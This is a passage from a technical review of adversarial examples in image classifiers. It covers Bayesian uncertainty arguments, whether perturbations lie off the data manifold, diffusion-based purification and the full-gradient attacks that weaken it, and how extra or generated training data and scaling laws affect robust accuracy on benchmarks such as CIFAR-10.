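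The invariance condition is a more serious problem because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Formally, it covers every transformation that leaves the label probabilities unchanged, including one that replaces one cat picture with another. A model that is invariant to all such transformations and classifies one cat picture correctly will classify every cat picture correctly. Adding a faint perturbation to a cat picture also leaves it a picture of a cat. If that counts as a transformation, the condition simply requires correct answers on adversarial examples. One could exclude perturbed pictures on the grounds that they have zero probability under the data distribution, but then the theorem allows the model to refuse to classify them.

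The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. They could be smaller than a single brightness step, and a model that refused to classify any slightly altered photograph would still satisfy the theorem. An attacker could then stop the model from giving useful answers but could not make it confidently wrong. The model's robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers, might be zero.

### Two training points for the concentric spheres

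Gilmer and colleagues had found adversarial examples exactly on their two spheres, which seemed to refute the idea that such inputs occur only where data are absent. Gal and Smith reply that rotating a point about the centre never changes its class, and that the network lacked this invariance. A rotation-invariant model's output depends only on the distance from the centre, so one training point at distance 1 and another at distance 1.3 are enough for it to classify every point on both spheres correctly. Gilmer and colleagues' network still misclassified some points after training on 50 million examples.

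A network with only rotation invariance can still give confident answers where there are no data, for example at distance 5. Averaging over the posterior is meant to prevent those answers. An ideal Bayesian network without rotation invariance would make no confident errors, but it could be confident only close to its training points and would reject nearly every valid input, which Gal and Smith call low coverage. A nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects distant inputs has the same problem.

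The reply is logically sound, but it works by giving the model most of the solution. Once a designer has built in that only distance matters, a 500-dimensional problem becomes a problem about one number. Gal and Smith concede that nobody can write down the corresponding list of transformations for photographs, but they take low test error as evidence that convolutional networks have learned sensible invariances anyway. The spheres are a counterexample, since Gilmer and colleagues' network had a perfect test score without having learned rotation invariance.

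In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) tried Bayesian inference on the spheres with a simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates. They trained it on 1,000 points and searched the spheres for the worst errors. With a single best setting of the weights, the classifier classified every validation point correctly, yet it gave the wrong class a probability of 0.999 at some point on a sphere. Averaging over 1,000 settings drawn by an accurate sampling method lowered that worst-case probability to 0.558, while average confidence in the correct class on ordinary points fell only to 0.976.

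Bekasov and Murray then changed the prior to favour similar weights for all the coordinates, as the symmetry of the spheres suggests. The worst case fell to 0.341, so the search no longer found any misclassified point, and confidence on ordinary points returned to 1.000. This is the best evidence that the two conditions work together. An ensemble that takes less computation, made by retraining the classifier on random resamples of the data, still had a worst case of 0.961, so averaging over just any collection of models is not enough. They also remark that detecting adversarial points is not the same as fixing them.

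### Whether uncertainty rises fast enough

Bayesian inference does not by itself guarantee the uncertainty condition. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere. A little data rules one out, and no epistemic uncertainty remains, even far from the data.

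A model's uncertainty away from the data depends on its prior over functions, which a neural network's architecture largely determines. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of unknown functions, and so can allow exact Bayesian inference. With the commonly used radial basis function (RBF) kernel, uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near training points. With ReLU networks, uncertainty did not follow the data in this way. In one test on pairs of MNIST digits, it was much lower for a picture of clothing than for a genuine test digit. Small networks sampled with HMC behaved much like the infinite ones. Gal and Smith had acknowledged that some architectures would fail the condition, but thought that deep ReLU networks met it in practice.

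Even with the well-behaved RBF kernel, the uncertainty condition is of little use against small perturbations unless the invariance condition also holds. In the earlier example, a perturbation moved a photograph from 10 to only 10.15 units from the nearest training picture. If that is the only training picture and the kernel's length scale is 10, the remaining variance rises from 63.2% to 64.3% of its starting value. No threshold could accept the photograph and reliably reject the altered copy. An invariance that treated the photograph as a version of the training picture would reduce the photograph's distance to zero, and the perturbation would then be easy to detect.

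### Tests with near-ideal uncertainty

To compare uncertainty with the true density of the data, Gal and Smith needed pictures whose density they knew. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into a code of two numbers, kept the codes for 0, 1 and 4, and put a small bell curve around each code. The sum of these curves gave a known density. They drew 5,000 codes from this density and rebuilt a picture from each to make a dataset called Manifold MNIST.

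When they attacked an ordinary network trained on these pictures, the density fell as the pictures became adversarial, though the digits still looked much the same. But every picture in this dataset comes from a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly any change to the pixels moves a picture off that surface and lowers the density, whether or not it fools a network.

They also sampled a Bayesian network with HMC and measured its uncertainty, as mutual information, on pictures decoded from an even grid of codes. Uncertainty was high where the density was low, as the theorem requires. But all the grid pictures came from the same autoencoder, so they lay on its two-dimensional surface too. The test covered unfamiliar pictures on that surface but not the small changes an attacker is likely to make, which move a picture off it.

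The attack experiment is a more direct test. Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that had won a competition for adversarial attacks. They drew a new network from the posterior each time they computed a gradient. As a control, they added random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations.

| Budget | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after the attack |
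|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost certain of its answers, while the HMC network became less certain, as the theorem predicts. The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the HMC network, but this is partly because noise disturbed that network much more than it disturbed the ordinary one. Izmailov and colleagues later found a similar weakness on a larger scale, when their HMC networks did worse than a single ordinary network on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

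The success rates count every changed label, whatever the confidence, so they do not show how many of the altered pictures meet the theorem's definition of an adversarial example. The rates also depend on the strength of the attack. A gradient from one randomly drawn network is a noisy guide to the average of all of them, so an attacker who averaged many gradients at each step might succeed more often.

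Gradients may also work badly here because they cancel when averaged over the posterior. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, considered very large networks with unlimited data and a prior that favours no weight setting. For each network that is sensitive in some off-manifold direction, the posterior then contains an equally probable one with the opposite sensitivity, so the average gradient in that direction is zero. The leftover random weights of the linear classifier described earlier would cancel in the same way. But while a zero gradient at a photograph gives the attacker no direction to follow from that point, there could still be a confident wrong answer a short distance away. Carbone and colleagues also doubt that anyone could check Gal and Smith's conditions in practice, because that would require knowing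 all the symmetries of the data.

### Holes in dropout uncertainty

HMC takes too much computation for most practical networks, so Gal and Smith compared it with dropout on the full MNIST dataset. They again used an autoencoder to draw a two-dimensional map of possible pictures and marked the mutual information at each point. Both methods had low uncertainty near the digits. Far from the digits, the dropout map had "holes", regions where mutual information dropped to nearly zero even though the HMC network was uncertain and the pictures decoded from those regions were nonsense.

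Smith and Gal suggest that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one good weight setting, so it misses very different settings that would give different predictions. Dropout can be overconfident between clusters of data as well as far from all the data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) placed two clusters in a five-dimensional space and found that dropout was often more confident between the clusters than at them. Exact inference in the corresponding infinitely wide network was less certain between the clusters.

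Gal and Smith used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It measures the network's uncertainty at each point of a grid on the map, picks the points farthest from the training data where the network is still confident, and turns those points back into pictures. In a trial with 15 pictures, the network classified 76% with confidence above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient method.

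They filled some of the holes by combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts. On MNIST, an ensemble of four lowered the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% when the perturbation was limited to 0.1. At a limit of 0.175, the rate fell from 91% to 79%, so most attacks still succeeded. On photographs of cats and dogs, they used mutual information, a measure of uncertainty, to tell attacked pictures from unattacked ones. The AUROC rose from 0.63 for one dropout network to 0.77 for an ensemble of five. At 0.77, if an attacked picture and an unattacked one are chosen at random, the attacked one has the lower uncertainty nearly a quarter of the time.

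## Are adversarial examples really off the data manifold?

Nobody can write down the manifold of natural images, so nobody can check directly whether an adversarial example lies on it. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, assume that a classifier labels every natural image correctly and that images of different classes are further apart than the attacker can move. If an altered image of a cat were a natural image, it would still be a cat, because no other class is within reach, and the classifier would label it correctly. Under these assumptions, a successful adversarial example is therefore not a natural image. It could still lie on the same smooth surface as natural images, in a gap between them. Real classifiers also mislabel some natural images, and an attacker might find one of those.

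Adding faint random noise to a photograph takes it off the data manifold but seldom changes how the network classifies it. The off-manifold view therefore needs evidence that adversarial perturbations lead off the manifold more directly than random ones, or that their off-manifold component causes the errors. Researchers can't compute the real manifold, so they look for this evidence using approximations, each with its own faults.

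| Stand-in | What counts as on-manifold | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Pictures it can rebuild from a short code | The rebuilt picture may be far from the real one, and a code that is too long adds unnatural directions |
| Generator for each class | Pictures it can produce | It produces some unnatural pictures and misses some natural ones |
| Nearest neighbours | Blends of a picture with similar training pictures | A blend of two photographs is often not a natural photograph |
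| Main directions of variation | Changes along the directions in which the data vary most | A flat space cannot follow a curved manifold |
| Density model | Pictures with a high estimated probability | A low probability does not show in which direction a picture has moved |

### The angle between perturbation and manifold

Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to test their claim that perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. In the first version of *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, they compressed a test picture into a code of $k$ numbers, changed each number slightly, and decoded the results. The small changes in the decoded picture span a flat $k$-dimensional space $M$, which stands for the manifold near that picture. They then made an adversarial perturbation $d$ with an L2 version of PGD and compared its length with the length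 of its projection onto $M$:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_M(d)\rVert}$$

A perturbation that lies entirely along the manifold has $R = 1$, and $R$ grows as the perturbation becomes more perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction in $n$-dimensional space has $R \approx \sqrt{n/k}$, because it spreads its squared length evenly over all $n$ dimensions. The last two columns convert the ratios into the share of squared length perpendicular to the manifold.

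| Dataset | $k$ and $n$ | $R$, attack | $R$, random | Perpendicular share, attack | Perpendicular share, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 3.68 | 7.00 | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 and 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.90 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 and 150,528 | 5.50 | 6.48 | 96.7% | 97.6% |

The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the data manifold on all three datasets, but on MNIST and ImageNet a random direction would have been even closer to perpendicular. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations pointed off the manifold more than a random direction would, and the difference was slight.

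Shamir and colleagues also found that the on-manifold part of the perturbation alone produced 8% of the change in the class scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. If the scores were linear and the perturbation followed their gradient, these figures would equal the on-manifold part's share of the perturbation's squared length, which was 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%. The off-manifold part produced most of the change in the scores, mainly because it made up most of the perturbation.

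PGD still found adversarial examples when confined to the manifold, but the perturbations had to be 3.6 times as large as those of unrestricted PGD on MNIST, 6.2 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as large on ImageNet. Confining PGD to off-manifold directions made the perturbations only 1% to 3% larger. On ImageNet, the average on-manifold perturbation had a length of 0.85, or about half a brightness step per value, which nobody would notice.

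The autoencoders only roughly approximated the data manifold. The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 one only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. They report that the reconstructed images were on average 7.9 units from the originals on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the perturbations were only about 0.30 and 0.15 units long. The mean squared errors in the same appendix imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the perturbations. The ImageNet autoencoder also uses 3,584 numbers to encode each image, although Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of that dataset's dimension is 43.

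They also tested artificial data, where they knew the manifold exactly. When they mapped 128-dimensional codes into 3,072 dimensions with trigonometric functions or polynomials, the first attack step pointed off the manifold much more strongly, with an $R$ of 32.8 for the trigonometric map and 18.1 for the polynomial one, against 4.9 for a random direction. With a linear map, which gives a flat manifold, $R$ was 1.0001, so the attack hardly left the manifold and leftover random weights can have had little effect. The labels may explain this, because the class depended on whether the average of 128 random numbers was above 0.5. That average is nearly always close to 0.5, so the network had to be very sensitive to changes along the manifold.

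### Likelihood and local dimension

A density model avoids the need to draw a surface. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole picture is a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A PixelCNN model trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures typically assigned attacked pictures a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than training and test pictures. The attacks targeted a separate classifier with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and PixelCNN's training used no information about the attacks or that classifier.

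A drop in likelihood of "several orders of magnitude" is smaller than it sounds for a picture with 3,072 values, because making each value only 0.01 bits harder to predict lowers the probability of the whole picture by a factor of about 1.8 billion. More importantly, Song and colleagues found that random noise also lowered the likelihood but reduced accuracy far less, so low likelihood cannot be what makes a perturbation adversarial. The drop in density that Gal and Smith saw on Manifold MNIST has the same weakness as evidence.

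*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) looks instead at how a picture's neighbours are arranged in each hidden layer of the network. Suppose that data cover a flat $k$-dimensional sheet evenly, and a point hovers at height $h$ above it. The number of data points within a distance $r$ is proportional to $(r^2-h^2)^{k/2}$, and its growth rate gives an apparent dimension of

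$$k\,\frac{r^2}{r^2-h^2}$$

The local dimension is 2 for a point on a two-dimensional sheet. For a point at height $h$ above the sheet, it is 11.5 when $r$ is 10% larger than $h$, because the point has no neighbours within distance $h$ and then gains many at once. Adversarial examples had a distinctive local dimension, which seemed to show that they lie just off the data manifold.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the measure was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on a different network. If local intrinsic dimensionality measured where a picture lies relative to the data, the choice of network should matter little. It may instead measure how strongly an attack disturbs the network it targets.

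These transfer attacks were not designed to evade the measure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used adaptive attacks on nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them, including local intrinsic dimension and PixelDefend, relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive an attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

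### Searching within a learned manifold

Gilmer and colleagues had already used an attack to find errors on a known manifold, the concentric spheres. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) did the same for more realistic data. They first made a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For each ordinary PGD example, they searched for the nearest picture that these transformations could produce. This was almost always the original picture, which meant that the perturbation had led almost straight off the manifold. They got the same result on handwritten characters, using 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold. But a random perturbation would look much the same in this test, because there are only six ways to transform a letter and 784 pixels, so over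 99% of a random direction's squared length leads off the manifold.

They then attacked the code from which a picture is generated. For FONTS, they could change the transformation itself. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generator for each class to keep the true class the same, and changed each of the generator's ten code numbers by at most 0.3. The attack succeeded on every dataset, though less easily than ordinary PGD, and it made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

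Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was clear for FONTS and handwritten characters but weaker for clothing, where the generated pictures were less like real test errors. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error on FONTS considerably when there were few training pictures.

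The generators did not always stay on the true manifold, as they produced some irregular letters and most of the altered faces were unrealistic. The pixel changes were also usually larger than those of ordinary attacks, so many would exceed the usual limit on perturbation size.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) restricted the direction of perturbations to CIFAR-10 images while keeping the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For each class, they ranked all 3,072 directions by how much the training images vary along them. An attack that used only the top 500 directions cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 12%. Using only the bottom 500 cut it to 22%, and unrestricted PGD cut it to 5%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones. However, Pope and colleagues estimated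 that the CIFAR-10 manifold has only 13 to 26 dimensions, so most of the top 500 directions may also lead off it.

Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attack, by contrast, had to move the input six times as far. The two results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions, while Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with 2,944 off-manifold ones. A network can be more sensitive to a typical on-manifold direction than to a typical off-manifold one and still be easiest to attack off the manifold, because the attacker has many more directions to combine there.

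### Purification as a test

If adversarial examples fooled networks only because they lie off the manifold, then moving every input back onto it before classification, which is called purification, should stop them. Song and colleagues' version replaces each pixel value with the one within a small range that is most probable under PixelCNN. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%.

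*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. But a white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole purification process, and storing every step takes so much memory that the original evaluation approximated the gradient. Stronger attacks with full gradients lowered robust accuracy to 46.84% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024).

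Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, lowered the figure further. Their attack saves the picture after each purification step, then recomputes the steps one at a time when calculating gradients. This gives exact gradients with constant memory but takes about twice as long. Because purification is random, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs and each final prediction over 50. On 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 93.33% without an attack to 42.75% with one. On 100 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 given purified pictures had 22% accuracy, down from 40.93% in the original evaluation. A cruder attack computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged and left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.08%, so a weak evaluation could make the defence look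 much more robust than it is.

Purification does not recover the original picture either. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures were 1.08 units from their originals before purification and 3.64 units away after. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often weakens or redirects it.

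Most of the added distance comes from the random noise. When Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers, purification pulled slightly different versions of a picture together, to about a quarter of their original spread. They explain this with normally distributed data. One step of size $h$ towards more probable pictures multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

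With $h = 0.005$, ten steps shrink a perturbation to 95% of its length in a direction with variance 1, and to 0.1% in a direction with variance 0.01. This kind of purification removes off-manifold changes and leaves on-manifold ones almost intact. In real diffusion models, a random perturbation also shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as the theory predicts.

Even so, an attacker who knew the fixed random numbers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.7%. Purification had shrunk random perturbations to 23.1% of their size, which would turn a budget of 8/255 into about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei calculated that the classifier without purification would withstand perturbations of that reduced size on 27.8% of pictures. The purifier thus works much like a cut in the attacker's budget, and the classifier is so fragile that the reduced perturbation is usually enough to fool it. The purifier's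 failures do not prove that the surviving perturbations lie on the manifold.

In practice the attacker does not know the random numbers DiffPure uses, which seems to account for much of its measured robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave attackers these numbers and found that the defence lost most of its robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, because a version of DiffPure with fixed noise had 67% robustness, compared with 88% for the random version. But 88% is about twice the robustness that DiffPure keeps against attacks using exact gradients, which suggests that the paper's attack was too weak to show which conclusion is right.

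The purifier's training data also matter. Du and colleagues tested purifiers based on a simpler diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 35.48% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7.65% with one trained on pictures of food. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was still 82.75% with the food-trained purifier. This fits the idea that purification works by pulling inputs towards a learned manifold.

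Attackers can use the same idea. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model to pull the picture back towards the natural-image manifold after every PGD step.

### Two kinds of vulnerability

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on PGD examples, examples from an attack on a generator's code, or both. The table gives accuracy under ordinary PGD first, then under the code attack. The code attack has no pixel budget, so only comparisons between networks under the same attack are meaningful.

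| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% / 10.7% | 5.4% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| On PGD examples | 95.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 8.5% | 38.9% / 7.2% |
| On code-attack examples | 2.1% / 96.8% | 3.2% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 27.5% |
| On both | 95.7% / 96.0% | 49.8% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 20.5% |

Training against one attack gave little protection against the other. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, training against one should have protected more against the other.

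Adversarial training also changes the remaining perturbations, which often come to resemble the target class. Similarly, when Salvatore and colleagues searched from noise, they produced recognisable animals only with highly robust networks. Shamir and colleagues saw traces of this in ordinary networks. The small on-manifold part of one perturbation opened the loops of an 8 to make it more like a 2, and in another it coloured the grass under a plane blue to suggest a ship at sea. These on-manifold changes had almost no effect on the networks' answers, but an attacker has more reason to use them once adversarial training has made noise-like changes less effective.

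The claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold therefore describes small, noise-like perturbations against ordinarily trained networks well, although on real photographs these perturbations lead off the manifold about as directly as random noise does. The claim does not cover meaningful changes made within a learned manifold, which behave more like ordinary test errors. It is also less convincing for the class-like perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks.

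## Does more training data remove the vulnerability?

If networks are fragile because they lack training data, more data should make them robust. Researchers can collect more natural images or add new points around each training image, as adversarial training does.

Training on more natural images does little to protect a network against small perturbations if none of the training images are perturbed. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified 97.88% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest attacks.

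Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures works much better but still leaves many test pictures vulnerable. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that withstood PGD on nearly all the training pictures but on only 47% of the test pictures. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly. The network had overfitted, learning to resist perturbations around its training pictures much better than around new ones. The usual remedy for overfitting is to train on additional natural images.

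### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one simple problem, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the learning method. Each input has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know and $g$ is normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The length of θ is about √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

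With $d$ = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, the noise in each coordinate is nearly five times the signal. Suppose the learner uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. The score of a new input is then a sum of 3,072 products. The signal adds up and most of the noise cancels, so the classifier is wrong only about 1% of the time.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise from the one training example, and their average absolute value is about 3.9. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the signal, the attack removes 98% of the average score and raises the error rate to nearly 50%. Averaging several training examples reduces the noise in the weights, and with five, the error rate under attack falls below 1%.

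A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust classification when ε is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and 0.25. If θ is drawn from a normal distribution, every method with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, errs on about half the inputs under attack. For $d$ = 3,072, √d is about 55, and multiplying it by ε² = 1/16 gives about 3.5, which is in line with the five examples in this calculation. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so the requirement is seven times as large. The proof leaves the constants open, so we can't use it to calculate how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need.

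In the lower-bound proof, one perturbation per class is enough to attack any classifier the learner might produce. Two classifiers trained on the same few examples therefore share adversarial examples, so a lack of data can explain some transfer. It does not obviously explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the classifier. In a second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Here, the number of examples a linear classifier needs grows almost in proportion to $d$. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a rounded value. Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding step to networks for MNIST and achieved nearly the best robustness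 then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

### Unlabelled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, so researchers looked for more images. They first added unlabelled photographs and had an ordinary classifier predict the labels. Later they used generated images. The table shows some milestones from RobustBench, all for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
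|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs, with a larger network | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 73.71% |

The 2024 result is still at the top of the leaderboard. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no model newer than 2024 among the 98 in this category. *VanillaBench* ranks another model, MeanSparse, first with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack designed for MeanSparse lowers its score to 73.10%.

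Networks and training methods also improved over these years, so the table overstates the effect of data. In a fairer comparison from the 2020 study, a network of the same design had a robust accuracy of 57.14% without the extra photographs and 65.87% with them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for another design, which reached 63.96% with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million. The network given 20 million images also trained for three times as long.

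It is surprising that generated images help, because the diffusion models behind the recent results learned from CIFAR-10's own training pictures and add no new photographs. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated pictures while keeping the length of training fixed in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). A vision transformer trained only on real pictures was 56.9% accurate against a 40-step PGD attack. Training only on generated pictures raised this to 73.6%, and the best mix, which was 90% generated, gave 73.8%.

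A plausible explanation is that the diffusion model fills the gaps between real pictures with new ones, and adversarial training then adds slightly altered versions of each. If so, the original 50,000 pictures contain much more information about robust classification than a classifier normally learns from them. Huang and colleagues found further support for this by training a classifier's internal responses to match those of a diffusion model, which raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% without any generated pictures. With 50 million generated pictures, the same technique added only 0.72 points, perhaps because the pictures had already provided most of the benefit.

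Huang and colleagues doubt that generated images help mainly because they are realistic, which is researchers' usual explanation. They point to earlier work that found generated images easier to classify than real ones. A classifier trained on easier images may learn simpler features, and theirs did use slightly fewer directions in its internal representation.

### The scaling law and its ceiling

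To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the results with the formula

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on unaltered and attacked test pictures, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $A$, α and β are fitted constants, while $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Adding weights shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but $E$ remains however large both become.

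According to the fit, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the 2023 record holder to train a network less than a third the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger network trained on 500 million real and generated images set the current record of 73.71%.

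That network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude in computation, so a small error in the fitted exponents could change it enormously. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method.

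Progress since then has been slow, which is consistent with the law. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a large vision transformer, higher than the top entry on RobustBench, where their result isn't listed. They used 50 million generated images and five times as many training epochs as the 2023 record holder. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result in 2026 was 72.03%, with a smaller transformer.

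### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that nobody could reach 100% accuracy on attacked images, because some might no longer show their original class. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, either before or after the attack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. The team members then classified the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones.

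If people correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling predicted by the scaling law. The match could be a coincidence, since one number comes from a long extrapolation and the other from three people judging images made to fool a particular network. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

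The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the picture now seemed to show an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Slight changes in shading, of at most 8/255 per pixel value, may be enough to make a small, blurry picture of a horse look like something else.

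These images are not valid adversarial examples, because their true class has changed or disappeared. Excluding them raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network still trails people by 17 points, so invalid images explain only part of the gap. They matter more for robust networks, because the perturbations that fool those networks often resemble the target class.

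### Models trained on web-scale data

Image models now learn from far more pictures than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on visible changes, such as geometric masks, unusual artistic styles and ordinary image damage. On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in training data. The fitted success rate falls from about 36% at the smallest dataset to 23% at the largest.

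Some of this gain probably comes from model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. CLIP models were mostly less robust than the size of their training sets would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues tentatively attribute to the poor quality of image-text pairs collected from the web. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time on the most robust model, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels on a much smaller, carefully selected set of images.

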